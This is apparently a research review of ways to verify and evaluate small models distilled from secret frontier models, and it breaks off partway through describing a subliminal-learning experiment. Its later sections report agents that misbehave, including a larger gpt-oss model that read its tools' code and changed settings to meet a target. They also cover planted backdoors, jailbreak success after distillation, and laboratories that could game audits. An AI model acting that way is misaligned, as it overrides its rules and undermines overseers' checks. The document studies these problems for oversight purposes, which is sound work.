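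The source model's replies also need proofs, and the cost of producing these seems to be falling faster. The company Attestable reported in August 2026 that it could prove the output of Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100. If the cost grows in proportion to model size, proving a billion tokens from a 160-billion-parameter source model would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $330,000. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls its results preliminary and has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the security of its proofs.

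Proving is slow partly because graphics processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use 256-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes across all layers.

Models normally train with floating-point numbers, while most proof systems convert everything to scaled integers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems verify the rounded computation and give no direct guarantee about the exact one. A laboratory that trained its analog normally and then proved an integer version of the run would have a valid proof about slightly different weights. It could instead train with integer arithmetic from the start and release that model, with some loss of quality.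 Akgül and colleagues report that their version raises perplexity by 2% to 3%. Das and colleagues offer a first theoretical proof system in which the prover and verifier both compute approximately, but they have not applied it to training a language model.

### Proving less than the whole run

A regulator could ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps, an approach the earlier system VeriML used for simple models. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks that repeat segments of a run, so 44 proofs would be enough to expose a run in which 10% of the steps were false.

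Suppose the distillation has 10,000 steps. Proving 44 of them would take about 4,400 GPU-hours at the thousandfold ratio, and committing to the weights after every step would take about 3,000 more. The total comes to roughly $91,000, about the price of the analog. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests a frontier laboratory could afford the procedure. Like any spot check, it could still miss a few false steps.

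A proposal that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026 also relies on sampling. The laboratory would record hashes of intermediate values during training. When challenged about a step, it would rerun the step on its own processors and prove that randomly chosen values match both the hashes and the actual floating-point arithmetic. Because the laboratory produces the hashes itself, it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The proposal therefore adds a device, ideally owned by the auditor, that records the traffic between machines during training.

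They estimated that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a frontier training run, mostly because the run has to be exactly repeatable. They expected a working prototype to take about three years. Their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it would leave out many current frontier models.

The privacy problem is also smaller for an analog, because the student's final weights are public and the main secret is the source model. If the laboratory lets the inspector see the replies, the inspector can repeat the student's training openly, and only a random sample of the replies needs cryptographic proof.

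Proofs about the source model may still reveal more than the laboratory wants. In Liang and colleagues' system, the auditor knows the model's architecture and therefore its exact size, which the analog proposal was meant to keep ambiguous. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would, in theory, keep the architecture private.

Liang and colleagues propose proving a model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Based on measurements of the main operations, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. This could help a regulator measure a secret source model, but it does not establish the model's origin. The paper warns against reading its certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

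### Two parties and a judge

Having someone else repeat the work takes far less computation than proving it cryptographically. In refereed recomputation, two parties run the same program on the same inputs, and a judge compares hashes of their results. If the hashes agree, the judge accepts the result. If they differ, the judge has to find out who is wrong without repeating the run.

*Verde* does this in two stages. The parties first compare the hashes of their checkpoints and rerun short segments of training until they find the first step on which they disagree. They then compare results within that step until they narrow the disagreement to a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Both parties agree on its inputs, so the judge performs the operation and sees whose answer is right. This would take very little computing power, even for a large model.

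The method works only if honest parties get identical results, which requires controlling rounding. *Verde*'s software for this added about 60% to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor. Two parties would therefore do 3.2 times the original work in total. For 1,000 GPU-hours of distillation, the extra work would be 2,200 GPU-hours, or about $27,000. If training ran five times slower, as in Gensyn's larger run across many machines, it would be 9,000 GPU-hours, or $111,000.

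Srivastava and colleagues compare their method directly with cryptographic proofs. On the same kind of image classifier, their method took 6 seconds per step and Kaizen took 22 minutes, 220 times as long. Kaizen's later figure of 882 seconds reduces the ratio to about 150. The method of Srivastava and colleagues relies on a trusted auditor who repeats the training, whereas *Verde* needs only one honest party and a judge.

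That honest party is hard to find for an analog. The laboratory wants the result accepted, and if it also chooses or pays the second party, there may be nobody to raise a dispute. The second party also needs the training data, and the source model if it has to regenerate the replies, so it cannot be a competitor. A national AI safety institute could do the work on an isolated cluster, but it would hold the secrets that a zero-knowledge proof is meant to protect. If it repeated only the student's training, it would need the replies but not the source model, and the origin of the replies would need a separate check.

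### Running distillation on secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The chip can also produce an attestation, a statement signed with a key that its manufacturer controls or certifies. The statement contains a hash of the software that the machine loaded, and the program can add hashes of its input and output files. A distillation job could run as follows:

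1. The laboratory and the regulator agree on a distillation program and record its hash.
2. The machine loads the program in protected mode. The regulator sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the program's hash so that the laboratory can't reuse an old attestation.
3. The laboratory's key server checks the attestation and releases the key that decrypts the source model.
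4. The program hashes the source model, the baseline checkpoint and the prompts, and stops if any hash differs from the one the laboratory lodged.
5. The program generates the replies, trains the student and hashes the final checkpoint.
6. The chip signs the full list of hashes. The regulator checks the signature and compares the last hash with that of the released model.

Companies have begun to build or design parts of this for running models. noze describes a Google system that gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation, and a research sketch by Anthropic and Pattern Labs with a key server that works similarly. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks on secure hardware so that auditors can test a proprietary model without seeing it.

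Distillation from a frontier model would need many processors at once. A source model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would fill 40 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The attestation would have to cover all of them, and the hardware would have to protect the data that passes between them.

Secure hardware is faster than cryptographic proof because the processor does the ordinary computation once. Even if protection made distillation 50% slower, the extra 500 GPU-hours would cost only about $6,000.

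Secure hardware requires trust in the chip and its maker. Anyone who could extract or obtain a signing key could attest to a job that never ran. Security researchers have published practical attacks on such hardware, including BadRAM, which tampers with how a machine addresses its memory. According to noze, NVIDIA's documentation states that the H100's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

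That exclusion matters more in an analog check than for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about intruders and dishonest staff at a company with a reputation to protect. In an analog check, the party under inspection may own the machine, keep it for months and want a particular answer. A regulator should therefore insist that the job run in a building the laboratory does not control. For international agreements, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a handful of companies make these chips. They think chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

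The estimates so far can be set side by side. The first two rows leave out the cost of proving the source model's replies.

| Method | Extra work for 1,000 GPU-hours of distillation | What the regulator relies on | Who can read the source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step | 1 million GPU-hours or more | The cryptography | The laboratory |
| Proof of 44 random steps | About 7,400 GPU-hours | The cryptography, and few false steps elsewhere | The laboratory |
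| Refereed recomputation | 2,200 to 9,000 GPU-hours | At least one honest party | Both parties, if they regenerate the replies |
| Secure hardware | 500 GPU-hours, if 50% slower | The chip maker and the site | The laboratory |

### The right program on the wrong files

A developer who wants a positive result can tune a model towards a statistical test, but it can't fake a sound proof or attestation. It can influence the result of these methods only through its choice of program and files, which they take as given.

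The program needs a careful reading because a valid proof could cover a distillation program with a learning rate so low that the student barely changes. If the baseline checkpoint were another company's finished model, the laboratory could release almost the same model with a valid certificate. A certificate therefore needs the same safeguards as a training record, which are a minimum amount of distillation and evidence about the baseline.

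The proof shows only that the replies came from the committed file. Connecting that file to the product still requires comparing it with the public service.

A commitment to a dataset likewise does not reveal what the data contains. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that partly remedies this. The developer first proves that the committed model was trained on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the data or the model, with a proof that the developer calculated it correctly. A regulator could use this to check that every document in the analog's training set also appears in the source model's, but not to confirm a description that depends on facts outside the files, such as a claim that people wrote the text.

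A developer who chooses the random seed can bias the model while following the training algorithm correctly, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. They propose proving that the result is close to the mathematically best model, but this works only for simpler models with a single well-defined optimum. For a released small model, the regulator could instead supply the seed after the laboratory has committed to everything else. It should also require the laboratory to register each run before it starts. Otherwise the laboratory could distil twenty student models, all with valid proofs, and release the one that reveals least about its flagship.

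## Measuring how closely the small model behaves like the large one

Small models distilled from the same large model may behave quite differently from it and from one another, so a true claim of origin doesn't guarantee similar behavior. To measure the similarity, an inspector has to ask both the source model and the released model the same questions and compare their answers. This comparison is poor evidence of origin, because unrelated models can also behave alike, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the small model in place of the large one.

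### Students that do not copy their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested whether students of image classifiers closely copy their teachers. A small network that read handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of new images. They then distilled a larger network, which sorts pictures into 100 classes, into a student of the same design. The two agreed on fewer than 80% of new images, even with the largest training set.

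The student was as large as its teacher, so it had enough capacity to match it. It fell short mainly because training did not find the right weights. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% only when the student's starting weights were more than a third of the way from random numbers to the teacher's finished weights. A lightly pruned model might therefore copy its source more closely than a distilled student that starts from random weights. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students always fell short of full agreement.

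The same is true of language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest by up to 10%, but more accurate students did not reliably give the teacher's answers more often. In two of six mathematics tests, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to be less accurate. A small loss of accuracy therefore does not show that two models behave alike, although Upadhyay and colleagues cite compression research reporting capability losses below 2% as evidence that analogs keep the core of the original.

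### Three measures of resemblance

Top-answer agreement is the share of questions on which both models choose the same answer. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, although no model learned from another.

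The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also serves as the soft term in distillation, compares all the probabilities instead of only the top answer. Suppose the source model gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the analog gives them 0.51 and 0.49. They choose the same answer, but the divergence is 0.62. If the source instead gives 0.49 and 0.51, and the analog's probabilities stay the same, they choose different answers but the divergence is below 0.001. Computing the divergence requires both models' probabilities over the same tokens or answer options, and it doesn't correct for accuracy.

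Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score that does make this correction. If each model's answer counts as a single choice, the score is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, and m is the number of options per question. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement between independent models whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree completely.

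Suppose the analog scores 80% and the source model 90% on a set of four-choice questions. If the two models were independent, they would both be right on 72% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.7%, so they would agree on 72.7%. If the observed agreement is 80%, the score is (0.800 − 0.727)/(1 − 0.727), or about 0.27, which means the agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

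The precision of this score also depends on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.18 to 0.36. With 100 questions, it runs from just below 0 to about 0.55, so the inspector could not rule out independence.

Goel and colleagues' full version replaces observed agreement with the probability that answers drawn at random from each model would match. This version can understate fidelity, because two identical models that always split their probability evenly between two options score 0. The divergence between them is also 0, but a divergence of 0 correctly indicates a perfect match, so an inspector should report both measures.

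Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice questions because no reliable measure exists for free text. Ramesh and colleagues compared written reasoning by counting shared phrases, but this count partly measures wording. For behaviour such as refusing a request, an inspector can instead sort both models' replies into categories and compare the results.

### What distillation does to refusals and bias

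Two studies show how much distillation can change a small model's behavior. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones using harmless instructions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-tuned models.

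| Behaviour | Comparison model | Distilled model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed, Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | Budathoki and colleagues |
| Harmful requests that succeed, Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | Budathoki and colleagues |
| Stereotyped replies to neutral prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% | Kini and colleagues |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | Kini and colleagues |
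| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% | Kini and colleagues |
| Private details leaked after prompts encouraging it | 96.5% | 49.7% | Kini and colleagues |
| Toxicity score on neutral prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% | Kini and colleagues |

Distilled models leaked less private information and were hardly more toxic, but they were more prone to stereotypes and less likely to admit ignorance. An average over all seven rows would hide that some behaviors improved while others worsened.

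Small details of the training recipe had large effects. The Gemma figure of 51.4% comes from training with the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed those markers, the figure fell to 19.2%. Both students had the same teacher and the same instructions, so both would satisfy the same provenance claim.

Kini and colleagues suggest using divergence from the comparison model as a warning sign, because the models that diverged most tended to have the worst regressions. But divergence can't replace measuring each behaviour. One distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters had a divergence of 357 on the toxicity prompts and only 12 on the questions about recent events. Yet on average, distilled models' toxicity barely changed, while their refusals on recent events fell by two-thirds.

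These comparisons show how much small models changed, but not how far they ended up from their teachers. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured both teacher and student. They suppressed the teacher's tendency to refuse by different amounts, had it answer harmless questions, and trained students of the same model family on the replies. At one setting, a Llama 2 teacher complied with 45% of harmful test requests and its student with 5%, while a Qwen 2.5 teacher complied with 59% and its student with 25%. Testing only the Llama student would have made its teacher seem nearly safe.

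An analog can also be less safe than its source. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a medical teacher model gave unsafe replies to 33 of 50 harmful prompts, the student's base model to 23, and the student to 43, so the student was less safe than either model it came from. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) also reports notable safety failures in students, although only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against their teacher. Because an analog can be either safer or less safe than its source, a regulator can't estimate the source's safety by applying a standard correction to the analog's results.

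Distillation can strengthen patterns the student model already had, which may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues traced smaller models' sentences to their origins and found that these strengthened patterns were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Confidence and honesty

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. This matters for honesty, because an overconfident model presents guesses as facts. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra help, such as a worked solution. One such method raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on science questions from 31% to 49%. Its average stated confidence also rose, from 90% to 97%, because the student had learned the certainty of a teacher that was given the answer.

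They then replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's actual success rate during training. Accuracy barely changed, at about 50%, but average confidence fell to 38%. Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore differ by nearly 60 percentage points in average stated confidence.

Whether a student inherits its teacher's overconfidence depends on the distillation method. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that overconfidence can pass to students, which then invent facts. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher was right 44.7% of the time with an average confidence of 74.5%, but training on signals read from inside the teacher produced better-calibrated students. This helps users, but a well-calibrated student would be a misleading proxy for the honesty of an overconfident teacher.

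### Resemblance across a large size gap

An analog with at most 5% of its source model's parameters will usually be less accurate, which limits how often their answers can match. Suppose the source scores 90% on four-choice questions and the analog 60%. They can agree on at most 70% of the questions: the 60% that the analog gets right and the 10% that the source gets wrong. Independent models would agree on 55.3%, so the highest possible corrected score is 0.33. If a law required 0.5, no analog with those accuracies could pass, even if it really derived from the source.

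Easy questions hide differences between the small model's behavior and the large one's. Ramesh and colleagues report agreement of 89.1% and 94.5% between small Qwen students and a 14-billion-parameter teacher on two sets of simple arithmetic problems, presumably because both models usually found the right answer. They also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher rather than the 14-billion one, so a very large source model may not be the best teacher for its own analog.

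It makes more sense to compare the models on behaviour that requires little knowledge, such as which requests they refuse, whom they stereotype and when they admit ignorance. To compare abilities, the inspector can use questions within the small model's reach, provided they are hard enough for both models to make mistakes. Agreement on refusals needs the same correction for chance as agreement on answers. If the source refuses 95% of harmful requests and the analog 90%, they would agree on 86% even if their lapses were unrelated, so it is more informative to check whether they fail to refuse the same requests.

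The next step is to compare the result with unrelated models of the same size. Goel and colleagues examined 130 models and found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, even across developers. A threshold based on older or weaker models would therefore be too easy to pass. Stanton and colleagues used a stricter control, a second student trained by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher. In many cases, this student agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as that teacher's own student did. Each such control for an analog would require repeating the distillation with another teacher, which would cost about $12,290 under the proposal's budget.

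Suppose the best unrelated models score 0.20 against the source and the analog from the first example scores 0.27. Given the two accuracies, 80% and 90%, the highest possible score is 0.63. The analog's score is then about 16% of the way from the unrelated models' score to the maximum. With enough questions, this resemblance would be statistically significant, but few researchers would accept the analog as a stand-in for the source.

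A regulator should therefore set two conditions for each property. The analog should resemble its source clearly more than unrelated models do, and the remaining difference should be small enough for the intended use. For refusals, the second condition might be that the two models comply with harmful requests at rates less than five percentage points apart. The laboratory should have to show this with enough data, because a small test can fail to find a difference even when the models differ widely. With 1,000 prompts per model and compliance rates near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points.

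### Tests that the laboratory knows in advance

If a laboratory trains its student model on the source model's answers to a published test, agreement on that test will rise. This is ordinary distillation and may not break any rules, but the score then measures agreement only on those questions. An inspector can estimate the effect by testing both models on new questions written to the same specification. If the corrected score is 0.60 on the published questions and 0.25 on the new ones, 0.25 is the better estimate of fidelity.

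A regulator could keep its questions, or probes, sealed until both models are fixed:

1. The laboratory lodges hashes of the source model, the released model and the distillation prompts.
2. The regulator draws questions from a private pool and lodges a commitment to the questions, the scoring rule and the thresholds.
3. A trusted machine runs both models with identical prompts and settings.
4. The regulator publishes the questions it used, so that others can repeat the test on the released model, and writes new ones for the next inspection.

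The regulator can easily create new probes from recent events. Kini and colleagues used news questions from August to December 2025, later than the training data of every model they tested. No laboratory can train on the answers to questions about events that have not yet happened. Such questions mainly test whether a model responds that it doesn't know when its training data lacks the answer, so the regulator would still need people to write probes for refusals, bias and other behaviour.

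The judge that marks the replies can also distort the result. Researchers often use another language model for this, and Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct, against 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A regulator should not use the laboratory's own model as the judge, and people should check a sample of the marks.

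### Safety tuning before release

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals, so a laboratory has good reason to tune a small model for safety before publishing its weights. Upadhyay and colleagues budget $8,603 for this. The tuning can make the analog more or less like its source. Suppose the source complies with 12% of harmful requests and the analog complies with 30% after distillation. If tuning lowers the analog's rate to 12%, the overall rates match again. If it lowers the rate to 3%, the analog complies only a quarter as often as its source, and researchers who study it will miss many of the source's weaknesses.

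A general comparison might not detect such tuning. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for correcting a finished student without the original distillation data. On students of GPT-2, the method improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5.3% to 8.6% and a measure of truthfulness by 1.6% to 4.8%, while perplexity on the distillation task worsened by at most 1.6%. The gains are modest, the models are small and the purpose is legitimate, but the results show that a developer can change the behaviour safety researchers care about while most of the model's output stays almost the same.

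The best remedy is for the laboratory to release a second copy of the small model, saved after distillation but before safety tuning. An inspector can then measure each property on the source and both copies to separate the effects of distillation and later tuning. The earlier copy will not always be the better proxy, because the source has had its own safety tuning and the small model may need similar tuning to recover behaviour that distillation weakened. Researchers could choose whichever copy is closer to the source on the property they are studying.

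A copy that refuses fewer requests is riskier to publish. The analog proposal already requires a security evaluation before release. If the earlier copy failed that evaluation, the laboratory could restrict it to the regulator and approved researchers, and everyone else would have to rely on their measurements.

The laboratory can also shape the earlier copy by choosing the distillation prompts, for example by leaving out subjects on which the source behaves badly. The training transcript would show which prompts the laboratory used. The inspector should also check that the copy matches the transcript's checkpoint from the end of distillation, because the laboratory could otherwise submit a model that had already had some safety tuning.

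## Whether research on the small model holds for the large one

Findings from an analog can fail to hold for its source even when both models refuse the same requests. Safety researchers would also use the analog to develop methods, such as a way to disable a back door (a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour), and expect them to work on the source. Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal depends on this. They write that interventions found in small open models "reliably transfer" to much larger proprietary ones, but several of the papers they cite support a narrower claim.

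### Moving a steering vector to a larger model

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour, for example by subtracting the average hidden state on texts without the behaviour from the average on texts that show it. Adding this "steering vector" to the hidden state as the model writes makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely.

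A larger model usually has longer hidden states, so a vector from a small model needs translating. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, do this with a matrix A:

$$h_T'=h_T+\alpha\,A\,v_S$$

Here v_S is the small model's steering vector, h_T is the large model's hidden state and α sets the steering strength. A is the matrix that best maps the small model's output embeddings (the vectors it uses to score each possible next token) onto the large model's, fitted on 100,000 tokens. If the small model uses 2,048 numbers per token and the large one uses 4,096, A has 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns.

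Researchers steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors translated from the 1-billion and 3-billion versions. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Each test question offered two answers, such as a million dollars today or a billion dollars in a year. In most cases, the translated vector changed the 8-billion model's choices much as a vector from that model itself did. Vectors also worked between different sizes of GPT-2, where subtracting them reduced toxic text.

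Upadhyay and colleagues describe the models' embeddings as almost identical in shape from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found this for output embeddings in the Llama family. The larger Llama models have separate input embeddings, which correlated poorly with those of other sizes. Gemma 2's embeddings also correlated poorly across sizes. Lee and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model only to compare embeddings, and the largest Llama model they steered had 8 billion parameters.

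The Llama pairs may also be unusually favourable. The 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models appear to be the pruned Llama 3.2 versions, which would have inherited weights from a close relative of the model the researchers steered. An analog trained from scratch would not have that advantage.

The proposal's other main experiment comes from Oozeer and colleagues (2025), whose lead author also co-wrote the proposal. Upadhyay and colleagues report that a small neural network translated a vector from Qwen 0.5B for use in Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3 3B. The translated vector cut the rate at which a planted back door fired from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the result with each model's own vector. Across seven behaviours, translated vectors usually came within 5% to 10% of the models' own. The larger models must have contained the back door too, since the rate started near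 100%. The experiment therefore tested whether a remedy transfers, not whether studying a small model would have revealed the problem in a large one.

Other transfers have had mixed results. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, translated vectors from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, and one of them made the larger model produce text about dogs. Lee and colleagues found low similarity between Gemma 2 embeddings, so similar embeddings are apparently not required for a transfer to work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved instruction-following vectors between chat versions of the same two sizes, but the effects were generally weak. The paper suggests this may be because the translation was fitted on ordinary web text, which lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

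Transfer can be poor even without a size gap. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve reasoning in one Qwen2.5 model and applied them, without translating them, to another of equal size. A base model gained only 38% as much from the instruction-tuned version's vectors as from its own, and 32% as much from the mathematics version's.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides the best evidence across a large gap in size. Vitenko built a vector in Qwen3 1.7B that makes a reasoning model re-check its work less often. On a test of school mathematics, it cut the text that this model generated by 45.8% and its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Translated copies of the vector worked in larger Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters, and shortened replies to a harder set of questions by 30% to 35%. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every size, because some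 of the checks were necessary. This shared drawback is encouraging for the idea of using a small model as an analog of a large one, since someone who had studied only the smallest model would have expected it in the largest.

| Transfer | Size gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues, as the proposal reports it | 3-fold and 6-fold | Close to native vectors |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3 | Up to 8-fold | Similar to native vectors in most cases |
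| Bello and colleagues, Gemma | 4.5-fold | Steering carried over |
| *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Gemma 2 chat models | 4.5-fold | Generally weak |
| Vitenko, Qwen3 | 138-fold in total parameters, 13-fold in active ones | Shorter replies, with a loss of accuracy on hard problems |

The proposal's size range would make the large model 20 to 200 times the size of the small one. Only the Qwen3 experiment compares models that far apart, and only by total parameter count. Reasoning length is also simpler to change than honesty or hidden goals.

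All these methods need the large model's weights or hidden states to fit the translation. Vitenko also tuned the vector's strength separately for each model. Outsiders with the small model could find a steering vector, but only the laboratory or an inspector could translate it and test it on the large model.

### Whether models represent the world alike

Upadhyay and colleagues explain these transfers by the idea that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this by finding each input's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and calculating the share that the models had in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also had more neighbours in common with image models when compared on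 image–caption pairs.

The highest score between a language model and an image model was 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours compared for each input. With the 1,024 pairs used in a later replication, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is strong.

That replication, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models inflate the scores, and so does picking the best match from many layers. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common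 measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As models become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, but there is little evidence that the distances between those things also match across models.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is only weak evidence that a small model can stand in for a large one. The comparisons are between image and language models, and two language models from one family probably have more in common. But similar representations don't guarantee that one model's steering vector will work in another. The hypothesis also predicts convergence among capable models. Huh and colleagues found that weaker models varied more, and they suggest that larger models should invent fewer facts and exaggerate biases less. If they are right, the small model will differ from the large one in two of the behaviours that safety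 researchers most want to study.

### What weak-to-strong generalisation measured

The proposal also cites research in which a small model helps to train a large one. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 and recovered over 90% of its performance on the benchmarks MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. They cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't report this result.

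Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Their small models came from the GPT-4 family, and they call the weakest ones "GPT-2-level" without using GPT-2 itself. They measured the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

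On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on a small model's labels typically recovered about half the gap between the small model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 90%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75%. Adding a training term that favors the large model's own confident answers raised the recovery to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to safety training, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The 22 datasets do not include MMLU, APPS or TruthfulQA.

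A share of the gap is also different from a share of the large model's performance. In the example, recovering 80% of the gap gives a score of 84%, which is 93% of the large model's best score. The small model reaches 67% of that best score with no help.

Even with the right figures, this research tests whether a small model's labels can bring out abilities that a large model already has. It doesn't test whether a fact about the small model is also true of the large one. It did find that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though their training rewarded them for imitating it, so an analog's mistakes could be a poor guide to its source's mistakes.

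### Behaviour that changes with size

Safety doesn't always follow capability as models grow, which weakens Upadhyay and colleagues' argument that the effects of interventions should be predictable because capabilities grow smoothly with size. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures how often models acting as agents misbehave. In its full scenarios, the rate was 12.5% for GPT-5.4, 14.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 18.5% for the smallest version, nano. When the scenario offered only an opportunity to misbehave, the rates were 8.9%, 18.1% and 20.2%. Nano's rate was about 1.5 times GPT-5.4's in the first setting and more than twice as high in the second, so no single correction would predict GPT-5.4's rate from nano's in both.

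Which size of model is safer also varies between model families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents a performance target that they can meet by breaking a rule. In 12.5% of cases, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model behaved safely and the 120-billion-parameter version did not. The larger model read the source code of its tools, found settings it could change and exploited them, while the smaller one ran the tools as they were. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in 1.2%.

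The gpt-oss result is the more worrying for an analog, because the misbehaviour depended on something the small model did not do, even though the large model was only six times its size. Researchers could study the smaller model for months and never see the problem, even if its developer had distilled it faithfully.

Very small analogs could also mislead researchers about safety. Across the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, *aiXamine* (2026) found that overall safety scores rose almost in proportion to size up to about 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. The proposal would allow an analog of a 160-billion-parameter model to have as few as 800 million parameters, well below that point. The same evaluation found that safety training mattered more than size, which is a reason to give the analog the same safety training as its source.

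Testing several small models and extending the trend to the large one would help only if the trend continued. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that some trends reverse or follow a U-shape as models grow. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters complies with 30% of harmful requests, one with 8 billion complies with 15%, and one with 160 billion complies with 25%. Someone who extended the trend from the two smaller models would wrongly expect the largest to be the safest.

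### Traits that distillation may leave behind

An analog might also lack traits that its source has. Whether distillation passes on a trait that the training text does not show is the subject of research on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves cats.
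2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
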